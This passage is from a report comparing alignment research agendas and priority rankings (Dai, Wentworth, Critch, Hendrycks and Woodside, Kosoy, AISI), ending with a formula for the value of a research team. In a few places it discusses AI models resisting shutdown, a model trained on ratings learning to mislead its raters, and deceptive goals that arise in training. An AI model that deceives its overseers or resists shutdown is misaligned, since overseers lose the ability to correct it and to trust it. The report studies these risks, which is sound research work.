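Much of the criticism was about the first premise. One commenter called it the "halt assumption" and doubted it, because unsolved alignment problems were already visible and development continued. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler, and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another commenter expected competition to make leaders deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third noted that software companies have long released products with known faults and fixed them later.

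Dai replied that his argument also works if one replaces "legible problems" with problems that are likely to delay deployment. His examples were a model that expresses a wish for human extinction or helps terrorists build a biological weapon. This narrower version is easier to defend but applies to less research. A commenter thought it extremely unlikely, for instance, that Anthropic would slow down because the document describing its model's values was poor. The commenter argued that if Joe Carlsmith had not gone there to work on it, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon but with a worse document.

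The objection also weakens Dai's positive advice. Let h be the chance that leaders delay release until a problem is solved, once they can see it, and suppose that otherwise the release date stays the same. In the example above, solving the last visible problem a year early shortens the expected delay by h years, and revealing the hidden one lengthens it by 2h years. If h is 10%, these changes are about five weeks and ten weeks. If leaders hardly ever wait, solving visible problems does little harm of this kind, but telling leaders about hidden ones also does little good. Researchers should then work on whichever problems are most important and tractable, whether or not leaders can see them.

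One commenter on Dai's later list of problems gave a more cynical reason for doubting that explanation would help. He argued that companies choose what is profitable, so they would refuse a solution to metaphilosophy even if someone handed it to them "on a plate". Another commenter replied that company leaders would definitely accept a solution to loss of control over AI, because they would die in such a catastrophe too.

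Both could be right about different problems. Leaders have a selfish reason to want an AI that accepts correction, at least from them. They have much less reason to delay a profitable product that may gradually lead its users to worse moral views. Dai was unsure how much conflict over AI comes from opposed interests and how much from mistakes. He thought people would have to override the market, for example through international agreements or government bans.

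Dai's premises also concern deployment, but as another commenter pointed out, a catastrophe could begin earlier, during testing or training. If so, leaders who refuse to release an AI until they have solved every visible problem may still be too late.

### Stepping stones and degrees of visibility

Dai himself raises the objection, paraphrasing Christiano, that people may need to solve a visible problem before they can solve a hidden one. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. This method addresses the visible problem of making current models behave well, but it may also give researchers the knowledge and skills to solve the less visible problem of aligning systems too capable for people to supervise.

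Dai would reply by questioning whether the harder problem depends on the easier one, and how promising the existing approaches to it are. He would also ask Christiano to consider whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

Experiments probably help with some agent-foundations problems more than others. Experiments on whether models resist shutdown could well help researchers develop a theory of corrigibility, because they show which failures the theory has to explain. It's hard to see how they would help anyone choose between one half and one third in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

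Visibility can also make a problem easier to solve. One critic argued that the best time for safety research is just before AIs become dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate the problems in real models and test solutions. Dai's comparison assumes equal tractability, but the critic replied that visible problems tend to be more tractable in practice, while conceding that they are also less neglected. If a hidden problem is a tenth as tractable as a visible one, it has to be much more important or much more neglected to be the better choice.

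For simplicity, Dai treats every problem as either visible or hidden, although he knows there is a spectrum. A commenter thought the spectrum mattered for problems in the middle, because trying to solve a partly visible problem is a good way to make it more visible. Logical induction, though only a partial solution, may have made the problem it addresses more visible to mathematicians. An engineer's demonstration of a failure can do the same for a company's leaders.

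A problem may be obvious to one audience and invisible to another. A participant in the discussion listed several reasons for this: the problem will affect only future systems, it takes a long chain of reasoning to explain, people have a mistaken picture of existing systems, or it is politically or emotionally inconvenient. Vingean reflection is hidden mainly for the first reason, since companies don't yet rely on AIs to approve their own successors, and anthropics mainly for the second. A demonstration with a system that resembles future ones might help leaders understand Vingean reflection, but explaining anthropics to them would take a very good teacher.

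A problem can also be hidden from decision-makers without being neglected by researchers. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, describes illegible problems as crucial issues that almost nobody is aware of. Dai's original definition requires only that leaders and policymakers miss them. He expects researchers and funders to miss the same problems, and they often do, but decision theory has many specialists and very few readers in government.

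### Wentworth's variant

John Wentworth came to a similar conclusion for a different reason. He is concerned that researchers often make the hidden problems worse while solving the visible ones, and his main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. He doesn't worry much that progress on visible problems will make leaders overconfident, and he is suspicious of any argument that people should avoid improving something because others will respond badly.

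He doesn't explain the example there, but the mechanism is probably this. If raters reward answers that look honest and helpful, training favours whatever produces that appearance, whether it is real honesty or skill at telling raters what they want to hear. Either way, the visible problem of a rude or obviously deceptive model disappears. But if the model has learned to tell raters what they want to hear, people have lost the signs that would have warned them, and the model has had practice at misleading its judges. Soares and Fallenstein had the same worry about penalising deception directly.

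Dai asked why Wentworth didn't worry about both effects, and compared his own argument to the usual argument against making AI more capable. Wentworth answered that someone who makes AI more capable is directly building something dangerous, whatever other people do. Dai replied that even a dangerous AI does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it, so the usual argument also depends on other people's mistakes.

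Wentworth's variant doesn't depend on leaders waiting for anything, so examples of reckless releases don't count against it. It does require evidence about particular methods. Researchers could train two copies of a model to stop the same bad behaviour, one with ordinary ratings and one with another method, then test both in situations where the raters would not notice deception. If the first copy deceived people more often than it had before training, ordinary ratings would have made the hidden problem worse. If neither did, Wentworth's concern wouldn't apply to that case, and solving the visible problem would simply be an improvement.

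### The problems Dai has tried to make visible

Many readers asked Dai for examples. He had left them out because a truly hidden problem would seem unimportant or confused to most readers, who might then reject the general argument. One reader suspected that many such problems "will have been neglected for good reason" and asked for an example of an alignment problem that had once looked like navel-gazing and now looked obviously important.

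Dai answered the requests with *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of topics he has written about. The philosophical topics include probability theory, decision theory, metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true), metaphilosophy, and the interaction between bargaining and logical uncertainty. The list also covers problems with particular proposals, including corrigibility, Solomonoff induction and "provable" safety. The rest is mostly about human weaknesses and strategy, such as the danger that AI gives people power that corrupts their values.

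The item on bargaining is the least familiar. A commenter on the LessWrong copy illustrated it with an AI that offers another AI a deal about what would happen if some digit of π were even. If it is the millionth digit, the other AI can calculate it and may find that it is odd, which leaves nothing to bargain over. If the digit is so distant that neither AI can calculate it, both may put the odds at about one half and agree to share. Digits in between can be calculated, but doing so may take more computation than the deal is worth. The agents' limits on computation would affect which agreements they make, and a theory of logical uncertainty that ignored bargaining would miss this.

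Of the six problems this report has followed, Dai's list clearly includes **counterfactuals and decision theory** and **metaphilosophy**. **Logical uncertainty** appears only in connection with bargaining. **Corrigibility** appears as a proposal whose difficulties people may overlook, which fits the distinction between an executive who wants an off switch and a theorist who asks who should control it. **Vingean reflection** and **ontology identification** don't appear by name, but Dai listed only the problems he has tried to explain himself, so their absence doesn't mean he thinks leaders understand them.

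He writes that some items have become more visible over time while others remain largely hidden from many important groups, but he doesn't mark which are still hidden. The only one he singles out is whether AIs will be competent at philosophy, which he says "seems largely still illegible and hence neglected". Of the six problems, metaphilosophy is by far the closest to that question.

Work on hidden problems may not entirely avoid the drawback of speeding up AI. A commenter pointed out that good philosophers need to reason precisely, notice when they are confused and turn the confusion into useful questions, and training an AI to do these things might make it more capable in general. Dai agreed that this was a major risk. He added that making an AI *seem* better at philosophy would be much easier than making it better, and would give people false security. He would prefer to stop or pause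 AI development and treat better AI philosophy as part of a fallback plan. Explaining the problem to leaders could help bring about a stop or pause without making any AI more capable.

Dai doubts that anyone could explain the whole list to everyone who needs to understand it. He suggests that it may be more effective to convince leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, which makes it very risky to base deployment decisions only on the ones they can. This message is much shorter, but leaders couldn't use it alone to decide when it would be safe to deploy, because there could always be another hidden problem. To act on it, they would need a rule for when to stop looking, such as a fixed period in which independent reviewers searched for new problems and found none that mattered.

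He judges his efforts by how many company leaders, officials and voters understand a problem better, rather than by progress towards solving it. He says his main weakness has been his limited reach beyond LessWrong. By that measure, a good writer who has proved no new theorems could do more for metaphilosophy than another specialist.

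## Published rankings and priority statements compared

Several researchers and a government body have published priorities for alignment research, but they didn't all compare the same things. Critch scored whole research areas, so his single score for agent foundations covers everything from decision theory to bounded rationality. John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy chose among problems inside agent foundations. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside left the field out because they considered only problems that people can study by experiment. So a problem can rank first on one list and be missing from another without anyone disagreeing about it.

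### Conditions for getting onto a list

In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein set four conditions instead of scoring problems, and mostly kept to problems that met them. A problem had to be tractable, uncrowded, unsafe to delegate to machines, and "focused", meaning that a solution would help people build aligned systems in particular, not just intelligent systems in general. They feared that people might otherwise build powerful AI long before they had the tools to use it safely.

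They considered program verification (proving that software does what its designers specified) crucial for reliable programs, but left it out because an active community was already working on it. Computer vision would fail the delegation test, because a capable automated engineer could improve it even if the engineer's own vision was poor at first.

Soares and Fallenstein called a problem "tractable" if it was concrete and people could make progress on it immediately. This is a weaker condition than having a good chance of being solved before the handover. Vingean reflection met their condition because mathematicians could start proving things about it right away, but years later they still had results only for limited kinds of agent.

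The conditions also explain why highly reliable agent design fills so much of their agenda: it had more questions they could already work on than either of their other two aims. They called a solution to value learning "vital" but gave it less space because they had less to propose. Page counts are therefore a poor guide to how important they considered each topic. They also did not rank the topics they kept.

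In 2019, Wei Dai published a list of alignment problems to which philosophers could contribute. It includes decision theory, metaphilosophy, ethics in infinite or very large universes, and how to combine the preferences of several people or AIs. Dai did not score the problems. He selected them by who could work on them, which is useful to a philosopher looking for a topic but less useful to a funder choosing between a philosopher and a mathematician. DiGiovanni's later list of wisdom concepts partly overlaps with Dai's, but he chose the concepts for a reason related to timing.

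The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, funds outside research through its Alignment Project. *Learning Theory*, one part of the project's research agenda, explains why each topic matters and lists questions under it, separating established questions from those on which AISI knows of no earlier work. The first three topics are training dynamics, generalisation, and how people can supervise AIs whose work they can't easily judge. Together they contain 15 established questions and 11 new ones.

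This is a simple way to show how neglected each question is, but the label is loose. For example, one of the new questions is how to describe hypotheses in a way that favours simple ones and still lets a computer find the best plan in a reasonable time. AISI itself mentions two candidates that Kosoy has already proposed.

### Two tables of scores

Critch published his scores in 2020 to help students and researchers who were thinking of changing subject. He considered only topics that groups were already working on and writing up, so metaphilosophy was very unlikely to appear. He ordered ten areas by the simplest situation each applies to, from one AI and no people to many of both. The table gives his scores out of ten and the helpfulness scores a reader posted in reply.

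| Area | People / AIs | Helpfulness: Critch | Helpfulness: reader | Educational value: Critch | Neglect in 2015 / 2020 / 2030: Critch |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | none / one | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 / 3 / 1 |
| Agent foundations | none / one | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 / 8 / 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | none / many | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 / 4 / 0 |
| Preference learning | one / one | 1 | 8 | 4 | 5 / 1 / 0 |
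| Side-effect minimisation | one / one | 4 | 7 | 4 | 6 / 5 / 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | one / one | 6 | 1 | 7 | 5 / 4 / 3 |
| Interpretability | one / one | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 / 6 / 2 |
| Fairness | many / one | 6 | 2 | 5 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Computational social choice | many / one | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 / 5 / 4 |
| Accountability | many / many | 8 | 6 | 3 | 8 / 7 / 5 |

Interpretability, which tries to make an AI's reasoning understandable to people, shares first place for helpfulness with accountability. Critch thinks technical research reduces the risk of extinction mainly by preparing for "governance demands", his term for social and political pressures on companies, such as a demand that their AI be fair. A company can call such a demand unreasonable if the method for meeting it is ten years away, but that is harder once researchers have published a method. He therefore favours areas whose results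 a regulator could one day require companies to use.

Critch gave agent foundations 3/10 for helpfulness because the research can do both good and harm. He wrote that an arbitrary contribution is not necessarily helpful, while one aimed at a real ethical problem could be "extremely helpful". Another reader pointed out that the table doesn't distinguish an area that can do both good and harm from one that does little. The difference matters a great deal to someone choosing a single problem, because their contribution doesn't have to be arbitrary. Critch gave the field 8/10 for educational value because he considered it the best of the ten at questioning faulty assumptions about safety.

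He also gave agent foundations the highest neglect score in all three years. In 2020 he thought about half of the world's progress in the area happened at MIRI, and he didn't expect academic work to grow much. He forecast slightly less neglect for 2030, with a score of 7, but MIRI has since closed its team, so that score may turn out to be too low. His forecast that interpretability would fall from 6 to 2 looks much better, now that a hundred or more people work on it.

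Critch's scores for human–robot interaction show that even neglect needs a definition. He rated the field's neglect 4/10 for 2020 based on how far it was from its ideal size, since he would like nearly all AI researchers to move into it and few had. He would have given 3/10 based on how small the field was, which matters more to someone who wants to shape a small field early.

In a 2022 post, the fifth in their series on "pragmatic AI safety", Hendrycks and Woodside rated research areas with one to three dots on each of three criteria. They required every area to suit experiments on machine-learning systems and to allow progress without making AI more capable in general.

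| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Power-averseness | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Automated moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Trojans (hidden harmful behaviour) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
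| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Machine learning for better judgement by leaders | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Nine of the twelve areas have three dots for importance, so that column barely distinguishes between them. No area has three dots in every column, and Hendrycks and Woodside didn't total the dots or choose a top area.

Some areas use experiments to study problems similar to those in agent foundations. Power-averseness means training an AI not to gain more power than it needs, partly so that people can shut it down and correct it. This is close to corrigibility. Automated moral philosophy means building AIs that can produce original philosophical arguments or find inconsistencies in existing ones. Hendrycks and Woodside thought nobody was working on it, and rated it as important and as neglected as honest AI, but harder. They didn't explain how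 to tell whether the arguments were good, which is the metaphilosophical part of the problem.

The ratings of interpretability show how much a missing criterion can matter. Critch ranked it joint first. Hendrycks and Woodside, who call it transparency, agreed that it was important but gave it the lowest mark for both neglectedness and tractability. They wrote that the field had long been well funded but had missed its own goals, such as finding a function that someone else had hidden in a network. Critch's ranking has no column for tractability, so it could not have reflected their low tractability mark even if he had agreed with it.

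A low mark may also be temporary. Hendrycks and Woodside postponed work on mesa-optimisers, systems that develop their own goals through training, because they thought useful experiments would require more capable AI. AISI now includes questions about how to detect when training produces such goals and whether the history of a training run would reveal what they are.

### Two people scoring the same ten areas

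The reader who replied to Critch used the same areas and scale, so the two sets of helpfulness scores can be compared directly. A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

To calculate it, number each person's areas from the least to the most helpful, giving tied areas the average of their places. For Critch, preference learning ties for the bottom two places and gets 1.5. For the reader it gets 9. The difference is 7.5, and its square is 56.25. The squares for all ten areas add up to 125. The usual formula then gives

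1 − (6 × 125) ÷ (10 × 99) ≈ 0.24

Correcting for ties lowers this to about 0.23. Two random orderings of ten areas would agree at least this well roughly a quarter of the time, so the scores are weak evidence that the two people share any view of what helps.

Preference learning alone accounts for 45% of the total of 125. It studies how to work out what people want in a form that an AI can act on. Critch gave it 1/10 for helpfulness, and the reader gave it 8/10. Excluding it raises the correlation to about 0.51 across the other nine areas.

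Critch separates alignment, which is getting an AI to do what a person or institution wants, from existential safety, which is preventing AI from doing harm comparable to human extinction. He accepts that preference learning helps with alignment, but expects companies to use it mostly to model their customers well enough to sell them products and advertisements. He also thinks progress in alignment brings powerful AI into use sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties about it. Dai later made a similar argument about visible problems.

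Preference learning could therefore get a low score from Critch even if failing to solve it would be disastrous, because he scores the effect of extra contributions, including the harm they do by speeding things up. A reader who considered only how bad failure would be could give it an 8 without disagreeing with him about any fact.

The reader gave no reasons for individual scores and admitted to making them up on the spot. For the three areas that involve many people, Critch's average is 7 and the reader's is about 3.7. For the four that involve one person and one AI, Critch's average is 4.75 and the reader's is 6.25. The reader seems to think more of the danger lies in the relationship between one AI and the people it serves.

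The reader who commented on the agent foundations score suggested why people might disagree about this. Some researchers, especially around MIRI, expect the first developer of general AI to gain an overwhelming advantage. Nearly everything would then depend on that one system's goals, so preference learning would look valuable. Critch expects many less powerful AI systems, which become dangerous as they interact with each other and with many people. An AI that faithfully serves its owner does little to prevent that, since the owners may have conflicting aims.

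Human–robot interaction doesn't fit the pattern. It involves one person and one AI, but Critch gave it 6 and the reader gave it 1. The technical results alone would give little reason for a 6, but Critch was relying mainly on how the work might influence AI researchers. He thought those who worked with robots and people would think more often about human desires and vulnerabilities, and he hoped that 100 determined researchers might start a wider move into the area.

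Critch and the reader may also have meant different things by "preference learning". The reader suggested separating shallow from deep ways of understanding what someone means, and thought Critch was mostly discussing shallow ones. Hendrycks and Woodside made a similar division. They avoided research on task preferences, such as which film someone likes, because people prefer smarter models, so this research makes models smarter. But they rated work on lasting values, such as wellbeing and friendship, three dots for importance.

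Critch was right about commercial use. Companies have since used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference learning, to turn language models into very popular products. The same training taught the models to refuse many dangerous requests, so its success doesn't show which score was more accurate.

A third reader, who had worked for a medical equipment company, liked the idea of preparing for governance demands but drew different conclusions from it. Regulators already require such companies to document every step of development and submit to audits, including for products that contain AI. Governments could apply the same rules to other AI companies without any new research. This reader therefore ranked interpretability, fairness and accountability lower, and corrigibility, which Critch hadn't included, higher.

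The first reader and Critch agreed much more about neglect than about helpfulness. Critch's 2020 neglect scores and the reader's 2022 scores have a rank correlation of about 0.81, and both ranked agent foundations first for neglect. Anyone can roughly see how many people work in an area, but scoring helpfulness also requires a view of how AI will develop and who will use the results.

### The problem that most plans need

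Wentworth avoids depending on one view of the future. He publishes an alignment plan about once a year, and *The Plan* (2023) describes a typical scenario in which things go well. In that scenario, people learn enough about agency and abstraction to read an AI's internal concepts reliably. They find a good description of what they want among those concepts, then redirect the AI's problem-solving towards it.

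He imagines many plans and works on what he calls robust bottlenecks, the problems that would block many of them, rather than trying to bring about this plan in particular. He compares this to trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940. Nobody knew which design would work, but building prototypes quickly and seeing the pattern of electric charge inside a material would have helped with almost any approach.

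Wentworth argues that a problem that blocks many known plans is also more likely to block plans nobody has thought of. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the world will follow a known plan, including a 60% chance that it will follow one that needs a certain problem solved. If three-quarters of the unknown plans also need that problem solved, the chance that a solution will be needed is 60% + (0.75 × 20%) = 75%. Even if unknown plans are nothing like the known ones, the chance must be between 60% and 80%.

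He puts abstraction first. The question is which features of the world many different minds will come to use as concepts, and how those concepts are represented inside them. *The Plan* gives several routes on which people would need an answer:

- **Interpretability.** Researchers often assume that a single neuron, or a single direction in a network's activity, stands for one concept. They then find that it responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this is because they chose the units themselves when they needed to discover the ones the network uses.
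- **Embedded agency.** A theory of agents that copy themselves, as bacteria do, has to define when one thing counts as a copy of another, although the copy is never perfect. He thinks this might be 80% of the problem.
- **Metaphilosophy.** He estimates that 60–80% of philosophy consists of finding precise definitions for intuitive concepts, which a theory of abstraction would make easier.

The percentages are impressions, and the last is the most doubtful. A theory of concepts might show that people who answer one half in the Sleeping Beauty problem mean something different by "confident" from people who answer one third, but it wouldn't settle which kind of confidence an AI should act on.

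A commenter on *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022) summarised Wentworth's view as being that solving abstraction also solves interpretability, value alignment and corrigibility. Wentworth was more cautious in 2023, when he listed corrigibility and self-copying agents among the problems that would remain after the theorem he hopes for. He thought others could already work on one part of corrigibility, finding a kind of goal that avoids the impossibility results MIRI had proved.

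The bottleneck criterion depends on which plans someone counts. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, John Wentworth still calls abstraction the most robust bottleneck, but only for plans that are "not-otherwise-doomed". He has rejected several popular ones. For example, he estimated about a 10% chance that developers could align AI by rewarding good behaviour in the obvious ways and fixing problems as they appeared. If that works, nobody needs a theory of abstraction, so someone who gives it a 50% chance will think the theory is needed at most half the time, however many of the other plans depend on it.

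A problem may also be insoluble even if many plans depend on solving it. Wentworth answers that partial progress is valuable, because even a slightly better understanding of abstraction would improve interpretability and help people ask AI researchers the right questions. This makes his choice less sensitive to deadlines. He would change strategy substantially only if he thought that roughly 18 to 24 months remained, which is how long he allows to assemble the best available plan.

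Wentworth judges neglectedness by whether companies are likely to solve a problem anyway, rather than by how many researchers work on it. Most technology improves because engineers build something, notice what is wrong and fix it. He expects companies to solve any alignment problem that can be solved this way, so he thinks people who want to make a difference should look for problems where this method fails.

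John's first priority has stayed the same, but the work under it has changed. He spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents. In the 2025 update, he says he and his colleague David Lorell are looking for the next result to build on, and describes this work as wide open. They could look for it in physical systems such as gases, or they could train different networks on the same world and look for what the networks represent in common. A funder who agrees that abstraction comes first would still have to choose between these approaches.

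### A programme in which every basic question counts

Kosoy's aim is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. People often ask her how a particular part of it bears on alignment. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she answers that any fundamental question about agency does, for the following reason:

1. Take any aspect of intelligent agency that people don't understand.
2. If an AI lacks it, the AI is probably not capable enough to protect humanity from other AIs.
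3. If an AI has it, people don't know how or why it works.
4. Alignment is a small target, so an AI with an important feature that nobody understands will probably miss it.
5. People therefore need to understand every aspect.

Someone who agrees with Christiano that there is a "massive crater" of acceptable behaviour will reject the fourth step. The second step is also open to doubt, because a limited AI could still be useful to people protecting themselves by other means, such as a treaty. Even if the whole argument is right, it can't help rank the questions, because it applies equally to all of them.

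*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* starts from AIXI and identifies five gaps between it and a satisfactory theory:

- Real agents have limited computing power.
- An agent should learn to do well in the world it is actually in, and AIXI is designed only to do well on average over many possible worlds.
- An agent may care about things it can't observe directly, such as how many people have malaria.
- AIXI describes everything from its own point of view, while the simplest scientific theories describe particles or fields and not what somebody sees.
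- People need a way to recognise agents that aren't ideal and work out what they want.

The second gap is harder to close than it sounds. Suppose an agent must choose A or B once. In one world, A leads to permanent success and B to permanent failure, and in another the results are reversed. The agent can't find out which world it is in without risking permanent failure, so no learning method does well in both. Most existing theorems avoid this difficulty by assuming that every mistake is reversible, but a theory of AI safety can't make that assumption.

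Kosoy puts the mathematical foundations ahead of applications. She ranks the theory of deep learning lower than its relevance to her foundations and alignment methods alone would suggest. She thinks today's networks may already contain something close to the learning method she is looking for, but she gives the theory lower priority because many academics study it and a breakthrough might make AI much more capable.

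AISI begins its learning-theory agenda with the subject that Kosoy ranks lower, because it wants researchers to predict during training when a model is likely to become deceptive, so that developers can intervene before the model does harm. Its interest in Kosoy's question about simple hypotheses is also practical, since an answer would let proofs about alignment apply to agents that can run on real hardware. Kosoy wants the answer because the theory is incomplete without it.

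Kosoy is fairly optimistic that her programme will lead to a solution, but finds it much harder to say whether it will do so in time, because most of the work remains. She disagrees with Soares's claim that adding people to an existing alignment programme doesn't help much, saying that hers has many well-defined problems that people can work on in parallel. This means that S, the work that can't be divided, is small. It may grow later, because she also expects to have to merge the separate results into one theory.

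If Kosoy is right, her programme should be a good place for extra money. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she asked for funds to hire a third researcher, but the funding website Manifund marks the request as not funded. Donors may have doubted the programme, or there may be few who can judge it. She was still recruiting in January 2026, when she invited applications for mentorship through the research organisation PIBBSS, according to a link under *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*.

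Kosoy also distinguishes alignment strategies from metastrategies, which helps in comparing these statements. A strategy is an approach to the technical problem, such as teaching AIs human values or having AIs do the research, while a metastrategy is an approach to finding a solution in time. Wentworth's search for bottleneck problems is a metastrategy, so people who favour different strategies could all use it. Kosoy's five gaps belong to one strategy, and someone who doubts that strategy has little reason to work on them in her order.

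### What the theorists agree on

Ontology identification comes up in all three of the theorists' programmes. Soares and Fallenstein included it in their work on world-models, it is close to the centre of Wentworth's work on abstraction, and it is the main difficulty in Kosoy's third gap. They reached it by different routes, which is some evidence that it matters, although they didn't reach it independently. Wentworth and Abram Demski both reviewed a draft of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, and everyone involved knew MIRI's work well.

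They agree less about logical uncertainty. Kosoy objects that logical induction lacks speed and focus, and that it guarantees only good beliefs. She wants a guarantee about how well an agent achieves its goals. A funder who supported "logical uncertainty" would have to decide which of these problems to pay for.

Corrigibility is on the 2014 agenda, and Wentworth thinks it is among the problems other people could start on now. Only Dai lists metaphilosophy as a separate problem. Wentworth thinks a theory of abstraction would help with it, and Hendrycks and Woodside include only the part that involves building an AI to do moral philosophy.

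In a 2026 history of alignment, Ngo argues for agent foundations as a whole but doesn't rank its problems. Wentworth's update of December 31, 2025 is more useful for ranking them.

### Which criteria each statement uses

None of the rankings or statements compared here used all five criteria to distinguish one problem or area from another. The most revealing omission is tractability, which only Hendrycks and Woodside scored. Soares and Fallenstein required it, and Kosoy argued that her whole programme is tractable. Relevance to trained systems is usually a condition for inclusion, so we can't tell from a list of experimental problems how theoretical work would have compared with them.

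Four of the statements also consider whether the research would make AI more capable or bring it into use sooner, which isn't named among the five criteria. Soares and Fallenstein had this in mind when they required problems to be focused. Hendrycks and Woodside discuss it for every area, Critch builds it into his helpfulness scores, and Kosoy counts it against deep learning theory. It belongs under importance, as a possible harm to subtract, but anyone who scores importance only by imagining the problem left unsolved will miss it.

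In the table, "yes" means that the criterion helped to select or score particular problems or areas. "Partly" means that the statement discusses the criterion but makes little use of it to distinguish between problems or areas, and "no" means that the statement omits it.

| Statement | What it compares | Importance | Relevance | Timing | Tractability | Neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
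| Soares and Fallenstein | Problems in theory | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Dai's 2019 list | Problems for philosophers | no | no | no | partly | no |
| Critch | Whole research areas | yes | no | partly | no | yes |
| Hendrycks and Woodside | Areas of experimental work | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Wentworth, in *The Plan* | Problems that many plans need | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes |
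| Kosoy, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* | Problems within one programme | partly | partly | partly | partly | yes |
| AISI | Questions in learning theory | partly | yes | no | no | yes |

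## Combining the criteria into one ranking

A funder who wants to use all five criteria at once needs a rule for combining them. One way to find a rule is to ask what has to happen for one more research team to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The problem has to arise in the systems that companies actually build. Everyone else, human or AI, has to fail to solve it in time. The team has to succeed, and developers have to use the result. Multiplying the chances of these events by the loss that a solution would prevent gives the value of the team:

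V = a × u × L × d × w

- a is the chance that the problem applies to the systems people build.
- u is the chance that nobody else solves it in time.
- L is the loss if it stays unsolved, in percentage points of catastrophe risk.
- d is the chance that the team then solves it.
- w is the chance that developers use the solution.

Each probability is estimated given that the earlier conditions hold, so d is the team's chance of success in a world where everyone else would fail, which may be much lower than its overall chance. L should likewise be estimated given that the problem applies, by comparing a world where developers use a solution with one where they have none, because a and w already cover the other cases.

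The formula divides up the older product of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance becomes a × L × w, the expected good of a solution. Tractability and neglectedness together become u × d. Without the team, the chance of a timely solution is 1 − u. The team succeeds in a fraction d of the cases where everyone else fails, so it raises that chance by ud, to 1 − u + ud.

Cotton-Barratt reached a similar product while asking whether a funder should pay for research now or a year later. If a solution brings a benefit B each year and people have already spent z on the problem, an extra dollar now is worth kB/z, where k measures tractability. He hadn't set out to reproduce the three-factor rule, and took the match as some evidence for it. In his model, a team gets credit for finding a solution a year sooner. V is zero if others would have met the deadline anyway, even though the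 team would still have freed those people for other work. He thinks counting that benefit rarely changes an estimate by more than a factor of two.

V also leaves out harm. If part of a result would make AI more capable, a careless developer could use that part and ignore the rest, so a low w doesn't make the research safe. Anyone using the formula should estimate the harm separately and subtract it.

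### Counting neglectedness twice

Crowding affects two of the five factors. Other people's future work lowers u, and their past work can lower d by using up the easiest ideas. Proper estimates of u and d already include these effects, so also multiplying by a neglectedness score counts them twice. Robert Wiblin made the same complaint about the three-factor rule in 2016, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance neglectedness tractability*.

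A score for L can also include neglectedness by mistake. Suppose two problems would each add 40 points of risk if nobody solved them, but u is 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Other things being equal, work on the first is worth four times as much. If someone scores L as the harm to expect from each problem as things stand, the scores are 0.8 × 40 = 32 and 0.2 × 40 = 8, which already include u. Multiplying by u again gives 25.6 and 1.6, so the first problem looks sixteen times as valuable. To avoid this, L has to be the harm expected if nobody solved the problem.

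Another mistake is to change the definition of the problem partway through scoring. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that narrow, well-chosen problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that people must use the same definition for every factor. In agent foundations, it would be easy to take L from the whole of decision theory and d from one theorem about the five-and-ten problem, but the combined score would then describe work that nobody can do.

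*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. The five-factor formula partly supports this, because u can't be more than 1. A problem that everyone else is certain to leave unsolved gets at most twice the u of one that others have an even chance of solving. A neglected problem deserves a much larger advantage only if its easy ideas are still untried, which is a claim about d that needs defending.

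### A worked example

Suppose problem A is well posed, like a conjecture that mathematicians could start trying to prove tomorrow. Problem B has no formulation yet, but people need an answer to it by the handover.

| | a | u | L | d | w | V |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Problem A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 30 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.096 |
| Problem B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 40 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.058 |
| Problem A, if AIs will probably prove it in time | 0.8 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.024 |

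A team working on problem A would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about a tenth of a percentage point, and a team working on problem B by a little over half that. The product a × u × L is 9.6 for both problems and d is the same, so A ranks higher only because developers are more likely to use its solution.

If AIs will probably prove A in time, A's u falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and B ranks first, even though A is as important, relevant and useful as before. B overtakes A once A's u drops below 0.24.

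Better AIs might also lower B's u. B stays ahead of the reduced A as long as its own u is above 0.25, so the reversal requires AIs to be much better at proving things than at working out what to prove.

The value of A may fall even further than the table shows, because a problem that strong AI mathematicians fail to solve is probably hard. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. Others have a 90% chance of solving an easy one and a 10% chance of solving a hard one. If they fail, the team has a 10% chance of solving an easy one and 1% for a hard one. The correct d is then 1.9%, rather than the 5.5% average of the team's two chances, because most problems that others fail to solve are hard.

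An AI can prove A only if somebody asks it to. OpenAI and its rivals may never think of giving their models a conjecture from agent foundations, in which case u stays high. But a researcher might need only an afternoon to do so, so a u that is high for this reason is a reason to ask an AI, not to have a team spend two years on the proof.

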